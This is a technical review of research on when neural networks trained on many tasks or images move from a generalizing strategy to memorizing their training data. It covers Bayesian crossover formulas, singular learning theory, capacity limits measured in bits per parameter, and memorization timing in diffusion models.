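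Wurgaft and colleagues do not give the fitted values of α and β in their text or appendices, so readers cannot calculate the exponent. Their ablations, which removed one parameter at a time, narrow the range of possible values. With β fixed at 1, the model penalized complexity far more than the transformers did, and without α it predicted a switch to memorizing that was much too rapid. This implies that β is below 1 and α is above 0, but both the linear and the faster-than-linear cases in the table meet those conditions.

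Real gaps need not follow power laws either. If the two predictors have code of similar length, p is close to 1 when the table of tasks is much smaller than the code, and falls toward β as the table becomes much larger. The exponent q instead rises with K. For urns, working out which of K known urns produced a sequence adds at most log K to the memorizing predictor's total loss, and close to log K when the sequence is long enough to identify its urn. The generalizing predictor's average added loss doesn't depend on K. If it were 10 per sequence, the gap would be about 5.8 at K = 64 and 3.1 at K = 1,024, and q would rise from 0.17 to 0.33. The predicted curve of log t* against log K therefore bends, and a single exponent describes it only over a limited range.

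### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the model on linear regression, urns and classification. For each configuration of the network and task, they trained 11 transformers with K between 4 and 4,096 and recorded their predictions throughout training, which gave a map of behavior over t and K. They then fitted one set of α, β and γ to each map so that the model's predictions matched the networks'. Across 72 maps, they varied the context length, the number of dimensions and the width of the feedforward layers. The fitted β was lower in wider networks.

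| Setting | Match with the networks' predictions | Correlation between posterior probability and relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | R² of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Urns | Rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

The match with the networks' predictions is averaged over all the maps for each setting. The correlations in the last column are a useful check because Wurgaft and colleagues did not fit the model to the relative distances. The model's small number of parameters also counts in its favor. An earlier method by Park and colleagues also treats a network's output as a mixture of predictors, but it fits the weights separately for every combination of t and K, so it would need more than 900 parameters on many of these maps.

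The high scores are less informative about the crossover, because over most of a map the network is close to one predictor or the other, and any model that puts the boundary in roughly the right place will score well there. The fit used 80% of the combinations of t and K and left 20% for validation. The held-out points came from the same grid, so they test interpolation better than prediction at larger K or longer training.

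The model also predicts that, at fixed K, the relative distance follows an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against t^(1−α). Wurgaft and colleagues found that such curves fitted their urn runs closely. But they gave each curve its own height, steepness and midpoint, so this tested the shape of the transition and not the three-parameter model. They also report that behavior changes most abruptly near the crossover, as the model predicts. This adds little independent evidence, because they calculated it from the fitted logistic curves, which always bend most sharply on either side of the midpoint.

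### Measured crossover times and the learning rate

The most direct test of the formula uses urns with eight ball types and sequences of 128 draws. Wurgaft and colleagues trained the networks for 100,000 steps with up to 128 urns, two million steps with 256, and ten million with 512. The crossover time grew faster than linearly with K, as the fitted formula predicted. The last two measured crossovers did not match the formula because the networks moved toward memorizing more slowly than predicted.

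In this experiment, the learning rate fell in proportion to 1/√t. Wurgaft and colleagues chose this schedule, a form of annealing, because networks with a constant learning rate often stopped partway. With 256 urns, for example, the relative distance leveled off well below 1, although the model predicts it will eventually reach 1. They draw a rough parallel with Gibbs sampling, a method of drawing random samples, in which slow cooling makes the process more likely to settle on the most probable state. In their networks with low to medium K, that state is the memorizing predictor.

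Annealing sometimes brought runs closer to the predicted path. On linear regression, it worked when the learning rate rose to its maximum over 500 steps but failed when the rise took 5,000. Its effect could also wear off in longer runs, which is how Wurgaft and colleagues explain the last two points.

The schedule also makes the measured growth harder to interpret. When the learning rate falls as 1/√t, its cumulative sum grows only as √t. If movement toward memorizing depended on that sum, a crossover that was linear in K when measured by the sum would grow as K^2 in training steps. The fitted α would then partly reflect the schedule, since α = 0.5 means that the effective amount of evidence grows as √t. The plotted crossover times come only from annealed runs, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the growth comes from the trade-off between fit and complexity. The two late points also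 make the measured curve steeper than the formula's, so the formula doesn't account for all of the growth at the largest K.

### A complexity penalty that grows with training

Carroll and colleagues reached a similar trade-off using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same output. The theory measures complexity by how precisely the parameters must be set.

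If a model has a single weight w and its excess loss is w², then after t examples, values with an excess loss much above 1/t are implausible, which leaves a range of width about 1/√t. If the excess loss is w⁴, the loss is flatter near 0, and the remaining range is wider, about t^(−1/4). In general, the fraction of possible weights that remains plausible shrinks as t^(−μ), where μ is the local learning coefficient, ½ in the first case and ¼ in the second. A network with P weights that all mattered independently would have a coefficient of P/2, and redundancy lowers it.

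The Bayesian cost of a solution after t examples is therefore

cost = t · loss + μ · log t,

leaving out smaller terms. The solution with the lower cost has the higher posterior probability. If memorizing has a lower loss by Δℓ and a higher coefficient by Δμ, the crossover comes when t · Δℓ = Δμ · log t, or

(log t*)/t* = Δℓ/Δμ.

This equation has two solutions when the right-hand side is small, and the larger one is the crossover. Unlike the complexity gap of Wurgaft and colleagues, the penalty here keeps growing, but only logarithmically, so the loss term eventually outweighs it. The equation has no α because the theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner that uses every example fully.

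The two conditions can give very different scaling. With the invented values in the table, doubling K doubles the ratio of the complexity gap to the loss gap, from 5,000 to 10,000.

| Condition | Crossover at K | Crossover at 2K | Local slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, α = 0, γ = 1 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Fixed penalty, α = 0.5, γ = 1 | 25 million | 100 million | 2 |
| Penalty growing as log t | 54,500 | 116,700 | 1.10 |

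With the growing penalty, the slope is only slightly above p + q, where p is now the exponent of Δμ. The much steeper growth in the second row comes entirely from α. The assumption about how efficiently a network learns therefore affects the exponent as much as the trade-off does. The gap in one theory also measures the size of a file, while the gap in the other measures the shape of the loss around a trained network's weights.

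Carroll and colleagues used their condition only to predict the general pattern. At low K, memorizing should have both a lower loss and a lower coefficient, so a network should learn to memorize directly. At intermediate K, memorizing should have a lower loss but a higher coefficient, which produces transience. At high K, the loss gap is so small that the network should not switch before training ends.

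To check this, they added small amounts of noise to the weights of their regression networks at the end of training and measured how much the loss rose. The estimated coefficient of memorizing networks increased with K and passed that of ridge regression at about the K where transience began, as predicted. But it stopped rising above K = 32. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have memorized an incomplete version of dMMSE. Some estimates at low K had also not fully converged.

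The plateau accounts for part of the delay, so complexity needs to account for less of it. The turning point came 4.6 times as late at K = 128 as at K = 32. If turning points followed the crossover condition with a constant Δμ, the loss gap would have to shrink almost fourfold as K quadrupled. The comparison is rough, because turning points are not crossovers and the learning rate was still rising.

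Carroll and colleagues also estimated the coefficient during training. For some values of K, it rose sharply near the turning point, as expected if the network were moving from a simple solution to a complex one. At larger K, the rise was weaker or absent, but the coefficient fell late in training at every K, which could have hidden a rise.

### Compressed files as a measure of complexity

The compressed length of a predictor's code does not account for how transformers work. Wurgaft and colleagues leave out the length of PyTorch, the software library that both predictors use, so an operation that is hard for a transformer to learn may take only one line of code. They consider this simple link between program length and a transformer's complexity a crucial limitation of their analysis.

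The measure failed visibly in three classification maps with 16-dimensional items. At low K, the networks were close to the memorizing predictor, but memorizing and copying had similar losses and compressed programs of about the same size, so the model had no basis for favoring memorizing. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the generalizing program's size by five for these three maps only. This improved the fit, but the model still gave memorizing too little weight at some low values of K.

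This weakness matters less for scaling than for absolute times. If the compressors overstated every complexity gap by the same factor, all the crossover times would change by a constant factor and the exponent would stay the same. The exponent depends on how the gap grows with K, and a table of unrelated tasks must grow in proportion to K under almost any measure of length. The fitted β must then convert that length into difficulty for a transformer.

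Turnbull and Simon's kurtosis experiment is harder to explain. Altering the kurtosis of a pool delayed memorizing, in one case beyond the end of training, even though the table of tasks kept the same number of entries. Turnbull and Simon made the altered pools symmetric, which should make them easier to compress, if anything. The memorizing predictors for the pools also performed similarly, so neither gap in the crossover formula obviously explains the delay.

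They found an even longer delay in a network with fixed internal features, trained on only four tasks in three dimensions. They chose tasks that averaged zero and were spread equally in all directions. The network began to generalize after about a million sequences but had not memorized the four tasks after a billion, even though a table of four tasks adds very little to the length of a program. The network was not a transformer, so it may tend toward different solutions, but the result shows that program length can be a poor guide to how hard something is for a network to learn.

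These results count against file size as a measure of complexity more than against the general trade-off between fit and complexity. In Turnbull and Simon's theory, the network also learns simple solutions first, but a solution is simple if a low-degree polynomial can express it. Their measure explains why kurtosis matters, since the memorizing terms that depend on kurtosis have a high degree. A Bayesian model with a prior based on polynomial degree might give the same order of learning. Nobody has yet used such a prior to predict crossover times across values of K.

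Singular learning theory measures complexity in the network itself, so it does not need a compressor. However, researchers can estimate the coefficient for a memorizing solution only after training a network that reaches that solution, and no network reached it at high K. The coefficient also depends on the architecture, so researchers cannot calculate it for the ideal predictors.

### Fitting a model to the behavior it explains

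Wurgaft and colleagues estimated α, β and γ from the same kind of behavior the model is supposed to explain. Their best defense is that three numbers could not reproduce hundreds of separate mixing weights unless the formula captured something about how behavior varies with t and K. The ablations support this, since removing any one of the three made the fit worse.

But a good fit doesn't identify the cause. The formula requires memorization to have a disadvantage that grows with K and an advantage that builds up with training, and a slow memorizing circuit could produce the same pattern as a prior against complex solutions. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain how gradient descent would carry out the trade-off. They refitted the parameters for each map, so the formula does not give a crossover time for a new architecture or optimizer until someone has trained networks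 with it.

By contrast, Turnbull and Simon derived transience in kernel machines without fitting anything to training curves. Their theory closely predicts the error of these machines as the sample grows. For transformers, they tested only the order in which memorization begins for different pools and gave no formula for the crossover time. The model of Wurgaft and colleagues gives numerical predictions for transformers, but it must be fitted first.

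Gibson and colleagues tested a different part of the account by intervening on Markov-chain networks. Slowing the gradient in one attention layer roughly doubled the value of K at the lower boundary, but did not change the loss or program length of any ideal predictor. One could fit new parameters to the slowed network afterward, but the two gaps alone would not have predicted the shift. This is evidence about the onset of generalizing, and nobody has reported the same intervention for the later crossover.

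### More than two strategies

The model allows only mixtures of one memorizing and one generalizing predictor. Describing the Markov-chain networks of Gibson and colleagues takes four predictors, because the networks can memorize or generalize using the frequencies of either single states or pairs of states. Wurgaft and colleagues expect that this choice of statistics would be straightforward to add to their model, but they have not added it. In principle, each predictor would have its own loss and complexity, and the relevant crossover would be between the two that use pair frequencies.

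A network could also memorize partially, for example by storing half of the tasks and generalizing on the rest. The formula suggests why the two-predictor model can still hold. When β is below 1, storing half of the tasks gives half of the improvement in loss but incurs more than half of the complexity penalty. So when the improvement from storing all the tasks just equals the penalty, the improvement from storing half is still smaller than its penalty. This argument assumes that all tasks are equally common and equally easy to store, which is roughly true in these experiments but not in natural data.

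The Bayesian account has more difficulty explaining the hybrid strategy that Singh and colleagues found, which recalls a label only if it also appears in the context. In the training sequences, the correct label always appears in the context, so the hybrid gives the same answers as pure recall. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their classification model to such sequences, so they would not have seen the difference. They note that their model does not yet cover sequences from outside the training distribution, where the two strategies give different answers.

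### Whether memorizing always wins

Both conditions give a finite crossover time for every K because the memorizing predictor always has a slightly lower loss on the training tasks. In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to dMMSE, those trained on 362 or more stayed close to ridge regression for all 150,000 steps, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended between the two.

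One possible reason is that the runs were too short. Wurgaft and colleagues favor this view because their networks drifted slowly toward memorizing even at high K. Carroll and colleagues are less sure. Their turning points near the boundary came at step 29,700 with 256 tasks and step 28,300 with 362 tasks, whereas one might expect them to fall close to the end of training if the runs were just too short.

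The networks may also have become less able to change. The boundary roughly coincides with the stage when the learning coefficient began its general fall. Earlier research on similar networks found that many weights collapsed toward zero during such a fall. Later training steps would then change the networks much less than earlier ones, and the crossover could happen far later than either condition predicts, or never. A third possibility is that a network of this size cannot represent dMMSE for several hundred tasks well enough to beat ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues found that the boundary was slightly lower in smaller networks, which suggests a capacity limit, but they reached no firm conclusion.

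## The capacity account: a limit on how many tasks can be stored

The Bayesian conditions compare ideal predictors, but a real network has a fixed number of weights, so it may approximate the ideal memorizing predictor only roughly. In the capacity account, this approximation gets worse as the number of tasks, K, grows. At some finite K, called K_max, the network's best approximation has the same training loss as the generalizing strategy. Above K_max, memorizing would raise the loss, so the network keeps generalizing however long it trains.

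The crossover time therefore rises without limit as K approaches K_max. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula has no K_max because its loss gap reaches zero only with infinitely many tasks.

### A delay that grows without limit

Gibson and colleagues looked for K_max in their Markov-chain networks by measuring the interval from onset to takeover. At each K they took the median of four seeds, and they fitted the medians with

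interval ∝ (K_max − K)^−γ

plus a linear offset. The best fit had a γ of about 2 and a K_max of about 7,000. The values below follow from that fit without the offset.

| K | Interval, relative to K = 1,000 | Local slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 3,500 | 2.9 | 2 |
| 6,000 | 36 | 12 |
| 6,900 | 3,600 | 138 |

The local slope in the last column is 2K/(K_max − K).

Gibson and colleagues did not derive the exponent of 2, but a simple calculation shows how a capacity limit could produce it. Suppose the memorizing circuit's loss approaches its final value as A/t^α, and this final value is below the generalizing predictor's loss by an amount proportional to K_max − K. The two losses are equal once A/t^α has shrunk to that amount, which takes a time proportional to (K_max − K)^(−1/α). With α = 0.5, the interval grows as (K_max − K)^−2. The exponent depends on α, so a capacity limit predicts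 that the interval diverges but not how steeply. The Bayesian formula would also diverge at K_max if it used the loss gap the network can actually achieve, so the two accounts are compatible.

A separate estimate of K_max comes from counting memorized chains. Gibson and colleagues counted a chain as memorized if the network's loss on sequences from that chain was at least 0.001 lower than the generalizing predictor's. Networks trained on an unlimited supply of chains have nothing to memorize, and their loss differs from the predictor's by about that much on a typical chain. The memorized fraction rose along an S-shaped curve during training, and they estimated its final level from fitted curves. Above about 256 chains, the networks memorized only some of them, and the final fraction fell along a straight line that would reach zero at about 5,000 chains.

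The two estimates agree only roughly, and both are extrapolations. Part of the difference may come from the margin of 0.001. A network that beat the generalizing predictor by 0.0005 on every chain would also beat it overall, but none of the chains would count as memorized.

A capacity limit also doesn't explain the fall toward zero. A store with room for 1,000 chains would hold half of a pool of 2,000 and a fifth of a pool of 5,000, and the fraction would never reach zero. Something other than capacity must make memorizing less worthwhile when there are many chains.

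### What limits the memorizing circuit

The circuit that memorizes from pair frequencies works in three steps. The first feedforward block, the encoder, turns each pair of neighboring states into a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence to form a task vector, which identifies the chain. The second feedforward block, the decoder, combines the task vector with the current state and outputs the stored probabilities for the next state. Gibson and colleagues confirmed the task vector's role by taking it from a sequence generated by one chain and inserting it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network then predicted the next state using the first chain's probabilities.

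They trained a simplified version of the circuit to find out which step sets the limit. It receives the pairs directly and takes a plain average, so it has no attention layers and cannot form an induction head. For each design, they searched for the K at which the model's training loss stopped falling below the generalizing predictor's.

- A second hidden layer in the encoder made almost no difference.
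- The limit grew roughly exponentially with the number of entries in the task vector, as long as the vector had fewer than 100 entries, the size of one chain's table.
- Removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers cut the limit about tenfold.

The number of chains the task vector can separate could plausibly grow exponentially with its dimension, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions does. This growth cannot continue indefinitely, because the decoder must store a table for every chain and its number of weights grows only linearly with the vector's dimension. With 100 or more entries, the vector can hold all the pair frequencies of a sequence. Given enough chains, the circuit then generalizes, even without an induction head.

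Gibson and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is mainly in the decoder, which has to produce the right probabilities for each task vector. This could explain why the memorized fraction falls toward zero, since a decoder that must separate thousands of similar vectors may retrieve every table less accurately.

However, the stripped-down circuit does not explain the figure of 7,000. The full transformer's decoder has one hidden layer, but the stripped-down circuit reached a limit of only about 100 chains with one hidden layer and needed two to reach between 1,000 and 10,000. The comparison is not exact, because the full transformer's decoder also receives the encoder's output for the current pair. Each training run lasted 400,000 steps, and a deeper decoder may learn faster as well as store more, so some of the difference between one and two layers could reflect speed.

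### Capacity in bits per parameter

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a network can store by training transformers on random sequences, which contain no patterns to generalize from. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 (2^11) possibilities, so a token carried 11 bits and a sequence carried 704 bits.

A network that has memorized a sequence makes it possible to write the sequence down in fewer bits, because a code can use short symbols for the tokens that the network predicts. If the network gives the correct token a probability of ½, that token costs 1 bit instead of 11, which means that the network has stored 10 bits about it. For n sequences,

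memorized bits = 704 · n − Σ log₂(1/p),

where the sum runs over all tokens and p is the probability that the network gives to the correct one.

Morris and colleagues trained each network on datasets of increasing size until the amount of information it stored stopped rising, and took that maximum as its capacity. A network with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. Capacity was close to 3.6 bits per parameter in networks with one to eight layers. Using 32 bits instead of 16 for each weight raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

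Other measurements are lower. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) reports about 2 bits per parameter for made-up biographies when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 when each appeared 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the method of Morris and colleagues to small transformers with random labels and finds 0.78. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) estimates 0.5 to 1 for random strings of 100 binary digits. It counts only strings that the network predicted with at least 90% accuracy, whereas Morris and colleagues also counted partial memorization. All these figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the weights that store the most.

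In these studies, capacity grows in proportion to P, the parameter count. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) attribute this result to short training and limited tuning. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, with up to 40,000 passes over the data, and searched extensively for the best training settings. The width needed to memorize every fact grew only logarithmically with the number of facts.

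The result need not contradict a fixed number of bits per parameter if P includes the embedding table, which holds a vector for each entity and relation. The number of weights outside the table grew only as the square of that logarithm. That is too few to hold all the facts, because K random facts contain at least K bits and each weight has a fixed number of bits. The table grew with the number of facts, so it must hold most of the information.

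The Markov-chain transformer of Gibson and colleagues, one of the networks in the crossover experiments, has about 91,000 weights, so at 3.6 bits per weight it could store roughly 330,000 bits. A Markov chain over ten states has 90 free probabilities.

| Chains | Bits available per chain | Bits per probability |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,290 | 14 |
| 7,000 | 47 | 0.5 |

With 7,000 chains, the network could store only a very coarse version of each table, which might well predict no better than counting the moves in a sequence, so a storage limit of this order is plausible. But memorizing was already incomplete just above 256 chains, where the network should have ample room. Even at 0.78 bits per parameter, it would have 3 bits for each probability. Limited storage is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, which fits the evidence for a bottleneck in retrieval.

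The same calculation suggests why Nguyen and Reddy found no capacity limit. Each of their labels carries one bit, so 50,000 item-label pairs contain 50,000 bits. Their feedforward network has at least about 300,000 weights, enough to store 150,000 bits even at 0.5 bits per parameter.

### Too little room or too little time

Nguyen and Reddy distinguish a capacity limit from a speed limit by whether memorization ever finishes, since a slow network with enough capacity eventually does. They applied this criterion to the lower boundary, but it needs to change for the later crossover. Gibson and colleagues' networks apparently never memorize every chain when there are between about 256 and 7,000 of them, yet they eventually beat the generalizing predictor. Memorization can therefore win while incomplete, if its final loss is lower than the generalizing strategy's.

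In Nguyen and Reddy's model, in-context learning fades only when s, which measures how much remains to be memorized, falls to about the strength of the weight penalty. If a capacity limit kept s above that level, in-context learning would therefore persist.

Comparing small and large networks does not separate the effects of storage capacity and memorization speed, because size affects both. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy found that larger transformers stored more random strings and needed fewer repetitions to memorize each one. The speed came partly from learning to memorize during training. When they replaced all the training strings with new, unrelated ones after 40,000 steps, accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had first risen. The attention layers had learned to pass on the contents of a string in a form that the feedforward layers could easily store. They call this meta-memorization,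 and estimate that the rate of memorizing grew as a power of training time, with an exponent between 2 and 6, and that the growth lasted longer in larger networks. A larger network should therefore have a higher K_max and also reach the crossover sooner when K is well below K_max.

Slow learning can also be mistaken for limited capacity. In one network that Morris and colleagues trained, the total number of memorized bits was nearly the same for most dataset sizes. But for the two largest datasets, with four and eight million sequences, it was about 18% and 45% lower after a million steps. By then the network had processed each sequence about 500 and 250 times, respectively, and Morris and colleagues expected the totals to keep rising toward the same capacity. Slow learning could also explain the falling fraction of memorized chains in the Markov-chain networks. Gibson and colleagues tried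 to allow for this by estimating the final level of each curve, but that estimate is least certain where memorization is slowest.

### Does generalization last at high K?

Raventós and colleagues argued that generalization lasts once K exceeds an upper boundary, their task-diversity threshold. In their smaller regression network, runs with K above the threshold approached ridge regression along nearly the same curve as a run with unlimited tasks, even over two million steps.

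The turning points also suggested a real change above 2^10 tasks. Up to that number, they followed a power law with an exponent of 0.47. Extending this law would put the turning point at 2^12 tasks only 1.9 times as late as at 2^10. But with more than 2^10 tasks, the networks were still approaching ridge regression when training ended, which was after the predicted turning point.

Raventós and colleagues also tested whether these networks were simply memorizing imprecisely. They replaced each stored task in dMMSE with a cloud of similar tasks and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better on new tasks than this blurred predictor. So if a capacity limit stops a network from memorizing, the network uses something closer to a true generalizing strategy, not a blurred memory of the training tasks.

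Adding layers to their smaller network raised the threshold, as the capacity account predicts. But the threshold also rose when each task had more coefficients, from roughly 2^14 tasks with 8 coefficients to 2^16 with 32, which is harder to explain by storage alone. If a network of a given size could store only a certain number of coefficients, the threshold should have fallen. One possible reason is that the two ideal predictors differ more in higher dimensions, which makes even an imprecise memory of the tasks more useful.

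Wurgaft and colleagues, who dispute the claim, found the same slow drift toward memorizing in regression as in their urn experiments. Over 100,000 steps, the relative distance kept rising even in networks that still generalized at the end. They expect all of these networks to eventually start moving away from ridge regression, although this might take very long training.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Suppose the two ideal predictors are 1 unit apart, and a network starts 0.2 from the generalizing predictor and 1.0 from the memorizing one. Later these distances are 0.15 and 0.9. The network has moved closer to the generalizing predictor, as Raventós and colleagues reported, but its relative distance has risen from 0.10 to 0.125, as Wurgaft and colleagues reported. Both descriptions are correct, but neither shows whether the relative distance will ever reach 0.5.

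The two groups also tested different ranges of K. The examples that Wurgaft and colleagues single out have 256 and 512 tasks. Raventós and colleagues' networks also turned toward memorizing at those values, so the drift does not contradict their claim about networks trained on several thousand tasks or more. But it shows that a network can still be moving toward memorizing when its error on new tasks looks stable.

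A longer run that shows a crossover at some K would prove that K_max is above that K, but one that shows no crossover wouldn't prove that K_max is below it. Suppose that the interval lasts 20,000 steps at K = 1,000, and that a run of a million steps at K = 6,500 shows no crossover. That result is consistent with a K_max of 6,000, in which case the crossover never comes. It is also consistent with a K_max of 7,000 and an exponent of 2, in which case the interval at K = 6,500 is 2.9 million steps. Gibson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, since the loss of their networks at high K was still falling slowly and might eventually have dropped below the generalizing predictor's.

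The learning rate makes long runs harder to interpret. Raventós and colleagues reduced it during training, so late steps changed the weights very little and a network could appear to have settled when it had only slowed down. But a constant rate seems to have stopped some of Wurgaft and colleagues' networks partway to memorizing. Near K_max, the possible gain from memorizing is tiny by definition, so small imperfections in the network can hide it.

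Changing how fast a circuit is learned would be more informative than training for extra steps, but Gibson and colleagues tried this only at the lower boundary. If a capacity limit sets K_max, slowing only the memorizing circuit should lengthen the interval at every K below K_max but leave K_max unchanged.

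## How the crossover moves with dataset size in diffusion models

The experiments so far varied the number of tasks, K. Diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, allow a similar experiment that varies the number of training images, n. In training, the network receives an image with random noise added and learns to estimate the original. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

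Training minimizes the average error on the n training images, and the estimate with the lowest possible error has a closed form. For a noisy image x with noise variance σ², it is

estimate = Σ wᵢ · aᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x − aᵢ‖²/2σ²),

where aᵢ is the i-th training image and the weights add up to 1. This is the same calculation as dMMSE, with stored images in place of stored tasks. Toward the end of generation, when little noise is left, nearly all the weight goes to the closest training image, and the output is a copy of it. A network that fits the training objective perfectly can therefore produce only its training images. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, contrast this with classification, where a network can fit every training example and still do well on new ones.

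In practice, networks reach this solution late or not at all. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 faces and generated images from the same starting noise. For a long stretch of training, both produced nearly identical images, so they must have learned something about faces in general. Then their outputs diverged, and each network's images came to resemble its own training set.

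### Three hundred steps per image

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured how the two phases depend on dataset size n. They trained convolutional networks with 4 million parameters on 128 to 32,768 small grayscale photographs of celebrities' faces. At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 images and counted the copies. They classed an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

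Image quality leveled off after about 100,000 steps, the onset time of the generalizing strategy, whatever the size of the training set. The fraction of copies stayed at zero until later and then rose. With 1,024 faces, for example, it was zero at 190,000 steps and 47% at 1.62 million. When Bonnaire and colleagues divided each curve of this fraction by its final height and plotted it against t/n, the curves for different n coincided and began to rise at about 300. The memorization time was therefore about 300 steps per training image, or 307,000 steps for 1,024 images and 9.8 million for 32,768.

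This time marks the start of copying, so it comes somewhat before a crossover in the strict sense. The losses on training images and new images separate even earlier, because a network must overfit for a while before it produces recognizable copies. Bonnaire and colleagues found that the time of this separation was also proportional to n, so the choice of marker changes the constant but not the exponent.

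The two times meet at roughly 330 images, where 300 steps per image comes to about 100,000 steps. With fewer images, copying starts before the network has learned to generate good new faces. Diffusion models thus have a lower boundary in n, much as transformers do in K.

### Steps and passes through the data

An obvious explanation is that a network needs to see each image a certain number of times. In t steps with batches of B images, it sees each of the n images t · B/n times. Bonnaire and colleagues used batches of 512 for all but the smallest sets, so 300 steps per image meant the same number of passes through the data for each of the larger sets. To test this explanation, they also trained with full batches, using all n images at every step. The table is based on an assumed 300 steps per image in both conditions.

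| n | Steps before copying | Passes with batches of 512 | Passes with full batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 153,600 | 153,600 | 153,600 |
| 1,024 | 307,200 | 153,600 | 307,200 |
| 4,096 | 1,228,800 | 153,600 | 1,228,800 |

The memorization time still grew in proportion to n when networks were trained on full batches. Each full-batch step uses every training example once, so if the number of repetitions determined when copying starts, it would start at the same step for every n. The evidence from faces is narrow, since the full-batch runs covered only 128 to 512 images. But Bonnaire and colleagues found the same growth in full-batch training on up to 4,096 points drawn from two overlapping Gaussian clouds in eight dimensions. It also held there with the Adam optimizer, although the generalization and memorization times both came much earlier.

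Memorization time depends on how much each image contributes to the weight updates, not on how often it is repeated. A full-batch step moves the weights along the average of n gradients, one per image, so each image contributes 1/n of the step. With batches of size B, an image takes part in only B/n of the steps but contributes 1/B of each, which again averages 1/n. After t steps, each image has contributed t/n steps' worth of change, whatever the batch size. Features shared by the images are not diluted in this way, because all n gradients push the weights in the same direction. This explains why generalization time does not depend on n and memorization time is proportional to n.

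Other experiments on batch size gave conflicting results. Favero and colleagues varied it from 8 to 128 in networks with one hidden layer and 128 training points, and the memorization time did not change. Marion and Wu varied it from 16 to 128 in large convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, and found that the memorization time was inversely proportional to batch size. This suggests that memorization in their networks depended on the number of passes through the training data. If the same relationship held up to full batches, the memorization time in steps would not depend on n, contrary to what Bonnaire and colleagues observed.

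The optimizer may explain part of the conflict. Marion and Wu used Adam, which scales updates by gradient size as AdamW does. Small batches give noisier gradients, so Adam would shrink the useful part of each update. But this noise falls only as the square root of the batch size, so the effect should be weaker than the one Marion and Wu found. The full-batch control rules out a fixed number of repetitions in the networks Bonnaire and colleagues tested, but it does not settle how batch size and n combine in other networks.

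### Deriving the linear law from eigenvalues

Bonnaire and colleagues derived the law in a random-feature model, a network with one hidden layer in which the first layer's weights are random and fixed, so only the second layer learns. The training set has n random points in d dimensions, and the hidden layer has W units.

The loss is a quadratic function of the trained weights, so gradient descent splits into independent directions. Each direction has an eigenvalue λ, which measures how steeply the loss curves along it. The remaining error in that direction decays exponentially, over a time proportional to

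W/(d · λ).

Large eigenvalues therefore mean fast learning. When W is larger than n and both are much larger than d, two blocks of eigenvalues affect the loss:

- One block has d eigenvalues of size about W/d. They reflect the distribution of the data, not the particular sample. Substituting W/d for λ gives a time that depends on neither n nor W, which is the generalization time.
- The other block has n eigenvalues, tied to the individual training points. They lie between s² + v²(√(W/n) − 1)² and s² + v²(√(W/n) + 1)², where s² and v² depend on the noise level and the activation function.

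If W is much larger than n, every eigenvalue in the second block is close to v² · W/n. The memorization time is then proportional to (W/d)/(W/n) = n/d, so it is linear in n and does not depend on the width.

The formula also shows how accurate the linear law is. At low noise, s² is small. If we ignore it, the local slope of log time against log n is 1/(1 − √(n/W)) for the slowest direction in the block and 1/(1 + √(n/W)) for the fastest. Bonnaire and colleagues use the slowest direction to define the memorization time.

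| n/W | Local slope, slowest direction | Local slope, fastest direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 1.46 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 3.41 | 0.59 |

Even with 100 hidden units per training point, the slope differs from 1 by about 0.1. A measured exponent slightly above or below 1 is therefore compatible with this mechanism. Which side of 1 it falls on may depend on whether researchers measure the time when memorization starts or when it ends.

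### Where memorization becomes impossible

In the random-feature model, when n exceeds W, the network cannot memorize its data even with unlimited training, because it has too few adjustable features to represent the memorizing solution. Some overfitting remains.

Just below this threshold, the time for the slowest direction grows as (W − n)^−2 if we again ignore s². Gibson and colleagues fitted the same exponent to the interval in their Markov-chain networks near K_max. The agreement is suggestive, but the time in the model does not truly diverge, because s² is not exactly zero. It levels off at about W/(d · s²). The fastest directions hardly slow down. Above the threshold, the memorizing solution no longer exists, and learning speeds up because the smallest eigenvalue rises again.

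Nobody has located this threshold directly in the face networks. Bonnaire and colleagues found the smallest n that gave no copies at the generalization time, then repeated the measurement at three and eight times that training time. The boundary moved to larger n each time, and they expect it to converge eventually to the capacity threshold. With 32,768 faces, the losses on training and new images were still close after 11 million steps. This could be an early sign of limited capacity, but the run ended only slightly after the point where the linear law predicts the first copies.

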